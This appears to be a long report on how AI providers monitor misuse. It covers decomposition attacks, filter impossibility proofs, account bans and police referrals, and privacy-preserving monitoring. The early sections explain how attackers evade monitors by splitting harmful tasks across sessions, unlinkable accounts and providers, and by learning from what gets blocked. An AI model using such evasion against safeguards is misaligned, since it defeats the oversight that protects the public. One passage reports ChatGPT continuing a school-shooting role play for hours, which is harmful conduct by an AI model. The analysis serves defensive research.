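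All these results come from synthetic data. Gemma wrote every agent message and invented every tool result, so the transcripts may be more uniform than real traffic. Claude Opus 5 marked where the harm began in the decompositions, and a model from another company that marked 40 of them chose exactly the same message in 27. In 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful decompositions, Claude found no concretely harmful action. The transcripts are also fixed, and the researchers acknowledge that a good score does not show how well a monitor would resist a deliberate attacker.

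### Linking a user's sessions

Even a perfect sequential monitor would miss a harmful task split across conversations if it started afresh with each one. *Magnet* addresses this weakness. Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that covers a user's whole history. It scores each prompt separately and keeps the 30 most suspicious out of up to 400. A language model then reads those 30 together and decides whether the user is harmful. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent ones, because a long run of harmless messages can't push out the important evidence.

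With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller, retrained Llama Guard 3, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on a judge that can detect patterns across many prompts. False positives still rose sharply when harmful prompts made up only a small part of a user's traffic. The provider must also store past prompts, or data derived from them, which reduces users' privacy.

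A monitor can also wrongly treat several people as one user, and their unrelated, harmless requests can then look like parts of a single attack. This could easily happen when an operator sends all its users' traffic through one account without identifying each user.

### Accounts that the provider cannot link

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, examined attacks that use several accounts the provider cannot connect. If three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful program, they could belong to three strangers or to one attacker who will combine the answers on a private computer. The traffic is identical in both cases, so a monitor that relies on traffic alone must treat them the same way, however well it analyzes the requests.

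The researchers worked out the cost of this ambiguity for an ideal monitor that knows exactly what each request provides. Their test set has 91 harmful programming tasks, which together need 365 pieces of code. In the simplest case, there is one harmless request for each piece, and nothing distinguishes it from the attacker's. To stop a task, the monitor has to block at least one of its pieces, which also means blocking the matching harmless request. Stopping all 91 tasks therefore blocks 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 25%. If the attacker gets only one attempt, the best possible trade-off is:

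attack success rate = 1 − B/D

- B is the average number of harmless requests that the monitor blocks.
- D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack, which is 91 here.

If the provider is willing to block only 1% of these harmless requests, B is 3.65, and the attacker succeeds about 96% of the time (1 − 3.65/91 ≈ 0.96). The full test set contains 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. On that set, stopping every attack would also block 17.5% of the harmless requests.

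The provider can detect misuse more easily if harmless users keep returning through accounts it recognises, because a sensitive request from a new account then stands out. But this advantage disappears once attackers can try repeatedly and learn from which requests get through. In one test, an attacker who learned this way succeeded in 99.4% of cases, compared with 47.2% for one who used a fixed approach.

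Sun and colleagues then tested ten actual monitoring methods, including adapted versions of several published designs. They allowed each method to block at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same code and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every method either broke those limits or failed to stop the attacks. On types of task new to the monitors, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

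For comparison, the researchers simulated a monitor that had a record of which answers end up with the same person. No provider has this information. The simulated monitor stopped every attack and blocked no harmless requests, so the record helped far more than any improvement in analyzing the requests.

These results differ sharply from the AUC of 0.96 in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, mainly because the tasks are different. The monitors in that benchmark read a complete conversation in which some steps look suspicious, whereas Sun and colleagues' monitors have to separate requests that are equivalent by design, without knowing which belong together. Real misuse probably falls between these two cases.

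Sun and colleagues also assume that attackers can obtain as many unlinkable accounts as they need. Brown and colleagues point out that each new account takes effort, may need another means of payment or proof of identity, and can create a suspicious pattern. They cite an espionage campaign in which the attackers split their intrusions into individually plausible requests. Anthropic disrupted it partly by identifying and banning the accounts. Stricter identity checks would make unlinkable accounts harder to obtain, so they can improve detection even if the monitor doesn't change.

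### Work split across several providers

If someone sends one part of a task to OpenAI, another to Anthropic and a third to an open-weight model at home, neither company can monitor the whole task. Sun and colleagues studied a single service, but their reasoning suggests this case is even harder. A single provider can compare all the requests it receives, even if it can't tell who sent them, but two providers can't compare theirs unless they share data.

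OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra covers users who combine steps across accounts, but the company can look for this only in traffic that reaches its own systems. Pramod and colleagues include the same limit in their formal model, where a monitor can observe only the agents its deployer controls.

They also recommend monitoring the coordinating agent's transcript when one AI agent hands out parts of a task to others. That transcript contains every request, so a monitor can read the whole plan. But if the attacker runs the coordinating agent on a private computer, no provider has the transcript.

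### What mathematical proofs rule out

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter that judges the meaning of text can be complete, even if a monitor could read everything. Their argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result about what computers can determine about programs.

The proof starts with a hypothetical perfect filter that blocks every program that would delete a victim's files and allows every other program. For any program P, we can write a new program that first simulates P without touching any files, then deletes the victim's files if the simulation ends. The new program is harmful if and only if P stops, so we could use the filter to determine whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program, so the perfect filter cannot exist.

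Glukhov and colleagues accept that this proof does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and limit the length of prompts and answers, so they add a second argument. If a model can write its answer in any code that the user can decode, any innocent-looking text might be an encoded harmful answer. A filter that reads only the answer would then have to block everything to be sure of stopping every harmful one.

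That argument assumes the model can apply any code without mistakes, which the researchers concede is not always realistic. It also does not cover the prompt, which a monitor such as Anthropic's input classifier can check for requests for coded answers.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a model that can produce any text, a perfect filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rules. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on certain phrases, but not for a ban on programs that would ever do something harmful, so every filter for that second ban makes infinitely many mistakes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for filters that check programs before an agent runs them, and adds that no finite blacklist can cover every dangerous program.

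A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them very rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use and any target error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones at a rate below the target. Their proof doesn't provide a general way to build such a filter, but it means that undecidability sets no minimum on the average error rate. Antivirus software faces the same theoretical limit and is still useful.

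A low average error rate is less reassuring when somebody is looking for the errors. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss each time someone uses the model:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

- α is the chance that the user is an attacker.
- σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter.
- λ is the least damage that such an output causes.

If one use in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds 10% of the time and causes at least $10 million in damage with each success, the expected loss is at least $1 per use. The filter's error rate on ordinary traffic doesn't change this figure. Judging a monitor therefore requires measuring how well attackers do against it, and a proof of undecidability can't provide those measurements.

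*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no prompt filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve. The model has enough computing time to uncover a harmful instruction inside the puzzle, but the filter does not. This matters because cascades depend on a first stage that uses far less computation than the model it protects.

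However, Ball and colleagues built these models for the proof, which relies on unproven but widely used assumptions from cryptography. The proof doesn't show that attackers could do the same to GPT-6 or Claude. It also concerns filters that work without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't rule out activation classifiers.

The proofs are more encouraging about monitoring actions. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on certain actions if the provider can list them and the monitor observes every action and can stop it in time. For example, a provider could stop an agent from making a payment without approval. It could not use the same method to stop all fraudulent emails, because sending an email is an ordinary action and the harm lies in the text. For rules that depend on meaning, Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate and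 the kind of use and attacker it assumes.

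## What happens after a request is flagged?

Most flags involve only the provider and the user. Usually the system blocks an answer or shows a warning, and in more serious cases staff review the account and may close it. A provider can also report the user to the police, but this is rare and largely at the provider's discretion.

### From a blocked answer to a closed account

OpenAI uses the whole range of responses. The mildest is to block a single answer and let the user carry on with other work. Under measures OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence or seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

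A company may warn the user that it has noticed the request. In November, OpenAI introduced a warning for people who ask ChatGPT for sexual material involving children. The Indian Express article *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 24-hour suspension and an on-screen alert that directs the user to specialised support. Users who repeatedly break the rules get a permanent ban. Warnings may deter people who act on impulse, but they also help anyone testing the monitor learn which requests trigger it.

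The provider can instead leave the account open and watch it more closely. OpenAI has automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single message would reveal. Waiting gives the provider more evidence, but the user may get harmful help in the meantime.

A restriction removes only some of the model's help. For example, OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra refuse most dual-use cyber requests from higher-risk accounts. To restrict a single user of an operator's product, OpenAI relies on the hashed identifier that the operator attaches to that user's requests.

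OpenAI would still need the operator's help to find out who is behind an identifier. Someone who signs up for the operator's product again with a new email address would probably get a new identifier.

Staff review a case before OpenAI takes the most serious steps. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They may dismiss the flag, refer the case for a more detailed review, or decide that the user has broken the rules or may commit violence.

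Reviewers can handle more real cases if the monitor sends them fewer false alarms. In early tests, OpenAI's new classifier for images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images but detected the same number of abusive ones. Each flagged image was therefore about twice as likely to be abusive (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9).

If the reviewers find a violation that justifies a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

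If the user is a teenager, OpenAI sometimes contacts the parents. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their child's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the child's account over violence. They may also get one if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Common Sense Media, a non-profit cited in CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, found that parents often received the distress alerts late or not at all when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

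### When OpenAI tells the police

OpenAI treats threats to other people differently from threats of self-harm. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, the company does not automatically refer suicidal users to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

OpenAI's threshold for reporting threats to others is an "imminent and credible risk" of harm. The threat has to be believable and the violence has to be expected soon, so a convincing plan for an attack next year might not qualify. In an earlier post, which Al-Sibai quotes, the company wrote more tentatively that it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Many users were furious to learn even of that possibility. By April 2026, OpenAI stated simply that it notifies the police when a conversation meets the threshold.

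This threshold excludes some very serious misuse. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that OpenAI had not told the police about users it banned after they asked about biological weapons and poisons. US law generally leaves that choice to the company. Imminence is a poor test for such cases, because a biological weapon could take months to make and the police would be most useful early on.

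Child sexual abuse material is an exception, because US law requires companies to report it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the national tip line in the first half of 2026. By comparison, the company made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the following three months.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then six people at the local secondary school. The attacker then died by suicide. Reports of nine deaths include the attacker.

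OpenAI's automated system flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. Mint, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes messages about gun violence sent over several days. Some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had considered banning the account and referring it to the police. They banned it, but did not identify "credible and imminent planning" from what they could see at the time.

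OpenAI also had more general reasons to be cautious about contacting the police. Mint reports that staff from several departments discussed about ten cases in the summer of 2025 to decide when to do so. The investigators wanted far more referrals than the 15 to 30 that OpenAI typically made each year. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company pointed out that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. The person who later carried out the attack was 17 when OpenAI banned their account.

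Two of the other cases involved school shootings. OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning one. It did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting teachers and classmates and uploaded a map of the school and photographs of himself with a gun. ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours. The Texas teenager has not committed any violence that employees know of, so the decision not to report him may have been right, but no one could have been sure of that at the time.

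Banning the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. The company had closed the first account without telling the police, so it lost track of a user who had worried its staff, and nobody else was following up.

OpenAI states that it would refer the same account today. Its criteria now cover users who pose a risk of imminent violence even if they do not discuss the target, means and timing. Experts in mental health and behaviour help to assess difficult cases. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds of its automated systems.

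Some of this work began before the shooting. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had started to refine its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". The letter does not mention applying the new criteria to accounts OpenAI had already banned. Such a review might have brought this account to police attention before the attack.

### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

British Columbia argues in a lawsuit that "one telephone call" to the national police could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, but the police already knew about some of the danger. They had visited the home several times because of the attacker's mental health, most recently in spring 2025. They had also seized firearms there and later returned them to their lawful owner, reportedly about a month before the attack. A warning about violent messages might have influenced the decision to return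 them.

US prosecutors have since charged another person with helping to plan the attack. They allege that the two discussed preparations in private messages from November 2025, five months after OpenAI banned the account. If so, the reviewers in June may have been right that no attack was imminent. The more serious problem would then be the threshold, which gave them no reason to report a credible danger that was still months away.

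Several groups are suing OpenAI:

- In March 2026, the mother of a wounded girl sued in British Columbia. Her lawyers later discontinued that suit and moved the case to California.
- On 29 April, lawyers for several victims' families announced suits in California. Mint counts seven.
- At the start of September, witnesses to the shooting brought 30 more. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), British Columbia's premier blames these on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation.
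- On 21 September, the province itself sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The province accuses them of negligence, of aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and of selling a defective product, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) noted in April that no court had tested the families' claims. Altman apologised that month for OpenAI's failure to alert the police, but his apology does not settle whether the company was legally at fault.

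The province also complains that OpenAI has refused to show officials the conversations. Without reading them, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision under the rules at the time or missed a clear warning.

In response to the shooting, Canadian ministers pressed OpenAI to change its practices and threatened regulation. Writing about the case in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) argues that companies should be more open about their decisions rather than simply report more users.

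### Users whom providers did report

OpenAI now reports many more people to law enforcement than it used to. It made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is more than 800 a year, over 26 times the earlier rate of 15 to 30. OpenAI gave no figures for earlier quarters and no breakdown by country or outcome. The rise may come from looser criteria, better detection, more threats or a mixture of these.

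In the best-documented case, other evidence supported the chat records. A 25-year-old man in Florida began talking to ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026. He soon threatened to rape and murder his former girlfriend, and wrote that he would kill her before the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May. Officers then found that he had also been harassing the woman directly, and she had saved screenshots of many of his messages.

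The man pleaded guilty on 13 August to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article based on USA Today. Under the plea agreement, the court gave him eight years' probation and withheld a formal finding of guilt, so he has no felony conviction on his record. The plea doesn't establish that he would have carried out the murder, but the woman was in real danger of at least further harassment, and OpenAI's report helped the police to stop it.

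Anthropic's referral in another Florida case is harder to assess. According to an arrest report described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), a woman told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she intended to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. The next morning, a message mentioned a new gun and a "last chance". Anthropic's system flagged the messages, and a human review team reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her on 30 September. The sheriff said she told officers that she used AI like a diary. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed how it handled her conversation.

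She faces a charge of making a written threat of violence. Business Today explains that the Florida law covers threats made in a way that allows another person to view them. Her lawyers could argue that someone who writes to a chatbot as if to a diary isn't threatening anybody. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic's staff had access to the messages and read them. The charge doesn't establish that she broke the law or meant what she wrote.

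Anthropic's policy allows it to share user data without a legal order if it believes there is an emergency involving imminent physical harm or death, but doesn't specify when it will do so. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) describes a second referral within six weeks, over an alleged threat to the company's chief executive, and complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for either referral.

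In a third case, a man in Brazil allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. Rijo reports that the man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that his client is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

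The sheriff's office in the first Florida case also received only the user's half of the conversation. Without the chatbot's replies, police may find it harder to tell a planned attack from a fantasy, because the replies may show whether the user was asking for practical help, venting, or playing out a story that the chatbot encouraged. ChatGPT's replies to the Texas teenager, for example, were part of an extended role play.

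### What investigations of accounts uncover

A flag can also lead to an investigation of an organised group. Investigators look for related accounts and compare the conversations with what they find on social media and elsewhere. OpenAI publishes some of the results in threat reports.

OpenAI's February 2026 report includes a covert campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help plan it. But the same user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations. Refusal would have been an adequate response to the first request alone, but by reading the others, OpenAI learned of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent, and it banned the account.

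OpenAI also found fraud, including a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, which it believes probably defrauded hundreds of people a month (Sophia, Reuters, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to write promotional text and advertisements, then pressed their targets to make large payments. Other accounts posed as law firms and impersonated real lawyers to exploit people who had already been defrauded. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) suggests that scammers use ChatGPT because it makes their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker.

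In October 2026, The Record reported OpenAI's account of two more influence campaigns. Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

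Both campaigns combined ChatGPT with older methods. Banning the accounts takes away one tool, but the operators still have their websites, contacts and false identities, and they can switch to another model. Publishing the details may do more good than the ban, because newspapers and other companies can then look for the rest of the operation.

### What the published cases leave out

Threat reports include only the misuse that a provider found and chose to describe. If OpenAI or Anthropic publishes twice as many cases next year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become twice as good at finding it.

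Some misuse becomes known only after an attack. The Southport Inquiry, which followed the murders of three girls in England in 2024, heard of more than 30 cases worldwide in which AI had helped people plan mass-casualty attacks. According to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, more than 70 people died in these cases, and the attackers used eleven models. OpenAI's witness said the number of examples involving ChatGPT was unsurprising, given how many people use it. These cases are evidence that monitoring misses some attackers or fails to stop them. They are much weaker evidence that AI caused the deaths, because some attackers probably used it for information they could easily have found elsewhere.

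Referrals of harmless people are even harder to count. When police visit someone, find no danger and leave, there is usually no court case, and the person has little reason to talk to a journalist. The table shows which outcomes the public is likely to hear about.

| Provider's decision | User would have attacked | User would not have attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the user | The police may prevent the attack. The public may hear of it if they bring charges. | The user gets a police visit or worse. The public rarely hears of it. |
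| Does not report the user | The attack happens, and the provider's decision may become news. | Nothing happens, and almost nobody learns that the provider considered a report. |

Even a provider that followed up every referral would have trouble distinguishing the two outcomes in the first row. If the police visit someone who then never attacks anyone, the visit may have prevented violence or been unnecessary. Evidence such as a weapon, a written plan or threats sent directly to the victim can help show which it was, as it did in the case of the former girlfriend.

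OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news stories in support, one about the Brazilian man who denies the accusations and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two examples out of more than 200 referrals are very weak evidence about the rest, particularly since the company chose them.

The missing numbers also matter for judging the decision about the Tumbler Ridge account. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 similar accounts a year and one of those users goes on to commit an attack. Reporting all of them would give the police one chance to prevent the attack, but the other 999 reports would be about people who would have hurt nobody. If there were only 20 similar accounts, there would be 19 such reports, and most people would probably think that worthwhile. OpenAI could estimate the real figure, but it has not published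 one.

More information may come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish the first of its twice-yearly Community Safety Reports. It will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples and data on how well the safeguards work. As Rijo points out, the company has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or the number of bans. To judge the threshold, outsiders would also need to know how many cases reviewers considered, how many they reported, and what the police found.

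## Can use be monitored without staff reading private conversations?

For business customers, the answer is largely yes. Since autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered systems in which software searches many requests for signs of misuse and staff see only an alert. The software still reads the conversations, and neither company offers these systems to people with an ordinary chatbot subscription.

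### Why monitors need stored conversations

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of the traffic from its business customers' software for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs may contain prompts, answers and classifiers' results. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because their conversations contain other people's secrets.

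Under zero data retention, a monitor can check each request but cannot compare it with earlier ones. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a security professional, but together they may suggest a planned attack.

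The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record of it. A provider could try to store very little, such as a suspicion score for each request. But in a decomposition attack every request may score low, so the monitor needs the text of earlier requests to detect how they fit together. Somebody therefore has to store that text, and the dispute in 2026 was about who should store it and who may read it.

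### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later models it considers similarly capable. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the change affected only organisations that had zero data retention, including those that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The company already kept the conversations of people on consumer plans.

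According to Anthropic, some attackers try a request hundreds of times in slightly different forms, and large operations such as espionage or extortion become visible only across many requests. The company has also seen criminals use credentials stolen from business customers. A thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time, so the provider has to notice a change in how the account is used.

Under the rule, no employee could read the stored data by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged it. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that the company's general policy allowed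 it to keep flagged content for up to two years.

Anthropic argues convincingly for storing data, but less convincingly for storing it for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company argued it needed to keep data for a "meaningful period of time" without explaining why that meant 30 days.

Many customers understood the reasons but still could not accept the rule. To let Anthropic store their data, they would have had to notify their own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on sensitive material. Some also operate under laws or professional rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. These customers had staff cleared to review such material, but Anthropic's reviewers were not cleared. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined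 to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

In its August risk report, Anthropic called retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span several requests, but predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors did not adopt one too. OpenAI did not adopt one. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the replacement was ready. For those customers, it apparently went without the monitoring it had called essential a few weeks earlier. It may have judged that large, well-known companies posed little risk, or been unwilling to lose them.

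### How OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI previewed its alternative on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that works roughly as follows:

1. The customer's software sends a request, and OpenAI's existing monitors check that exchange by itself.
2. The customer stores the prompt and answer on infrastructure it controls. Alternatively, OpenAI stores them in encrypted form, and the customer controls the keys.
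3. Automated systems read related exchanges together and look for patterns of misuse.
4. If they find one, OpenAI receives a signal that gives the category and severity of the activity. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act on the signal. The customer can investigate in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

The signal contains very little information. Suppose it can name 8 categories and 4 levels of severity. It then has 32 possible values, and the most that one signal can reveal is:

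log₂(8 × 4) = 5 bits

That is as much information as the answers to five yes-or-no questions. Even so, a signal about biology from a drug company may hint at what the company is working on, and a series of signals reveals more than a single signal does.

*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report, dates the start of the rollout to September. OpenAI had promised a technical paper for the same month, and its developer documentation now refers customers to one. The documentation also describes important exceptions to zero data retention.

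OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for certain models. Under an arrangement called Private Retention, it then stores the customer's content encrypted on its own servers, and its staff may not read it unless the law requires them to. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary for investigating or preventing severe risks, it applies a stricter arrangement called Safety Retention, under which staff may read content that classifiers flag as possible violations.

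OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before it uses either arrangement. This protects honest customers from secret inspection, but it also warns dishonest ones to be careful.

### Anthropic's encrypted alternative

Anthropic calls its replacement Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It developed the system with more than 100 customers, including all the US banks that regulators class as globally important, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A public beta opened to eligible customers on 23 November.

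Customers still have to keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but they can keep them in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which carries out occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. "Zero data retention" therefore describes only what Anthropic keeps. The customer still has the conversations, and a hacker could steal them.

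When the software detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case". This record contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or answers. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer's security team looks up and reviews the transcripts, then reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the conversations.

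When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data never leaves its systems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that support for Microsoft's service is still to come.

| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Who may read flagged content | Status |
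|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or its cloud partner | Anthropic's approved reviewers | In force since June 2026; customers on EFS are exempt |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer's staff | Public beta since November 2026 |
| Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | The customer | The customer's staff | Rollout began in September 2026 |
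| Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted form | OpenAI's staff only if the law requires it | In OpenAI's current terms |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff | In OpenAI's current terms, for specific customers |

Anthropic and OpenAI started from opposite positions and now have very similar systems. Anthropic moved towards more privacy because it was competing for business customers, while OpenAI moved towards more monitoring because misuse is difficult to detect one request at a time.

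### What the technology can guarantee

A statement that staff cannot read stored conversations is only a promise by itself. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, which appeared before either system launched, distinguishes what a company's employees can access from what its systems can access. The provider's software has to decrypt encrypted data to scan it. Customer-held keys stop an employee from browsing the storage, but they don't limit what the scanning software does with the text.

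Confidential computing addresses part of this problem. It processes data inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that other programs on the same machine cannot read. This protects data during processing, while ordinary encryption protects it only when it is stored or sent across a network. The AI company Cohere describes its use of this method in *Encryption & Key Management*. The processor generates the keys that encrypt its memory, never exposes them to software outside the sealed area, and destroys them when the environment shuts down.

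The customer also needs to know what is running inside. Remote attestation provides proof of this in four steps:

1. When the environment starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that only genuine hardware has.
3. The customer's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version.
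4. If they match, the device sends the data, encrypted so that only this environment can read it.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) combines both techniques to run AI features on private messages.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. A program that secretly copied every prompt to the provider would have a valid fingerprint, so somebody has to inspect the program first, and then each new version. Monitors change often. If the provider publishes the monitor so that anyone can check it, attackers can study it too. An independent auditor who inspects it in confidence would be a reasonable compromise, though customers would then have to trust the auditor.

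Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these techniques can improve both safety and privacy. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and the question of whom to trust among the remaining challenges.

Private Safety Processing mainly protects stored content, but OpenAI's servers ordinarily still process prompts in readable form when the model answers them. To close this gap, OpenAI is testing Private Inference with a small group of businesses, as Sam Altman announced on 25 November. It uses confidential computing and attestation to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while the model processes them (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). OpenAI has not set a date for a general release.

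A provider can still monitor such a service if the monitor also runs inside the sealed environment and sends out only its verdict. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models this way, does something similar. Its *Security and Privacy FAQ* states that when its chat safeguards detect a violation, the company keeps the flag and the conversation's identifier for enforcement, but not the content from that check.

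Providers can also study use without examining individuals. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses Claude to summarise conversations without personal details, then groups similar summaries and describes each group. Analysts see a group only if it includes enough different users. If the minimum were 50, for example, they could discover a new scam that 300 accounts were running, but would learn nothing about one person with an unusual plan. Clio can therefore reveal kinds of misuse that classifiers weren't built to detect, but it is poor at catching a lone attacker.

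| Technique | What it protects against | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-held keys | Staff or thieves who gain access to stored data | The monitoring software, which decrypts the data |
| Confidential computing | Staff and other programs that try to read data during processing | The chip's design and the software inside the sealed area |
| Remote attestation | A provider that secretly changes the software | The chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the software |
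| Group summaries | Analysts who would otherwise read about individuals | The provider, which still has the conversations, and the model that removes personal details |

### The objection to monitoring private conversations

A person can accept that this technology works and still object to a machine that reads everything people write to an AI model. Some of the harm occurs even when nothing is flagged. If people know that software scores their questions but not what it looks for, they have good reason to avoid whole subjects. A novelist may not ask about poisons, and someone troubled by violent thoughts may not mention them to an AI model or anyone else. These people don't appear in counts of false positives because they never send the prompt.

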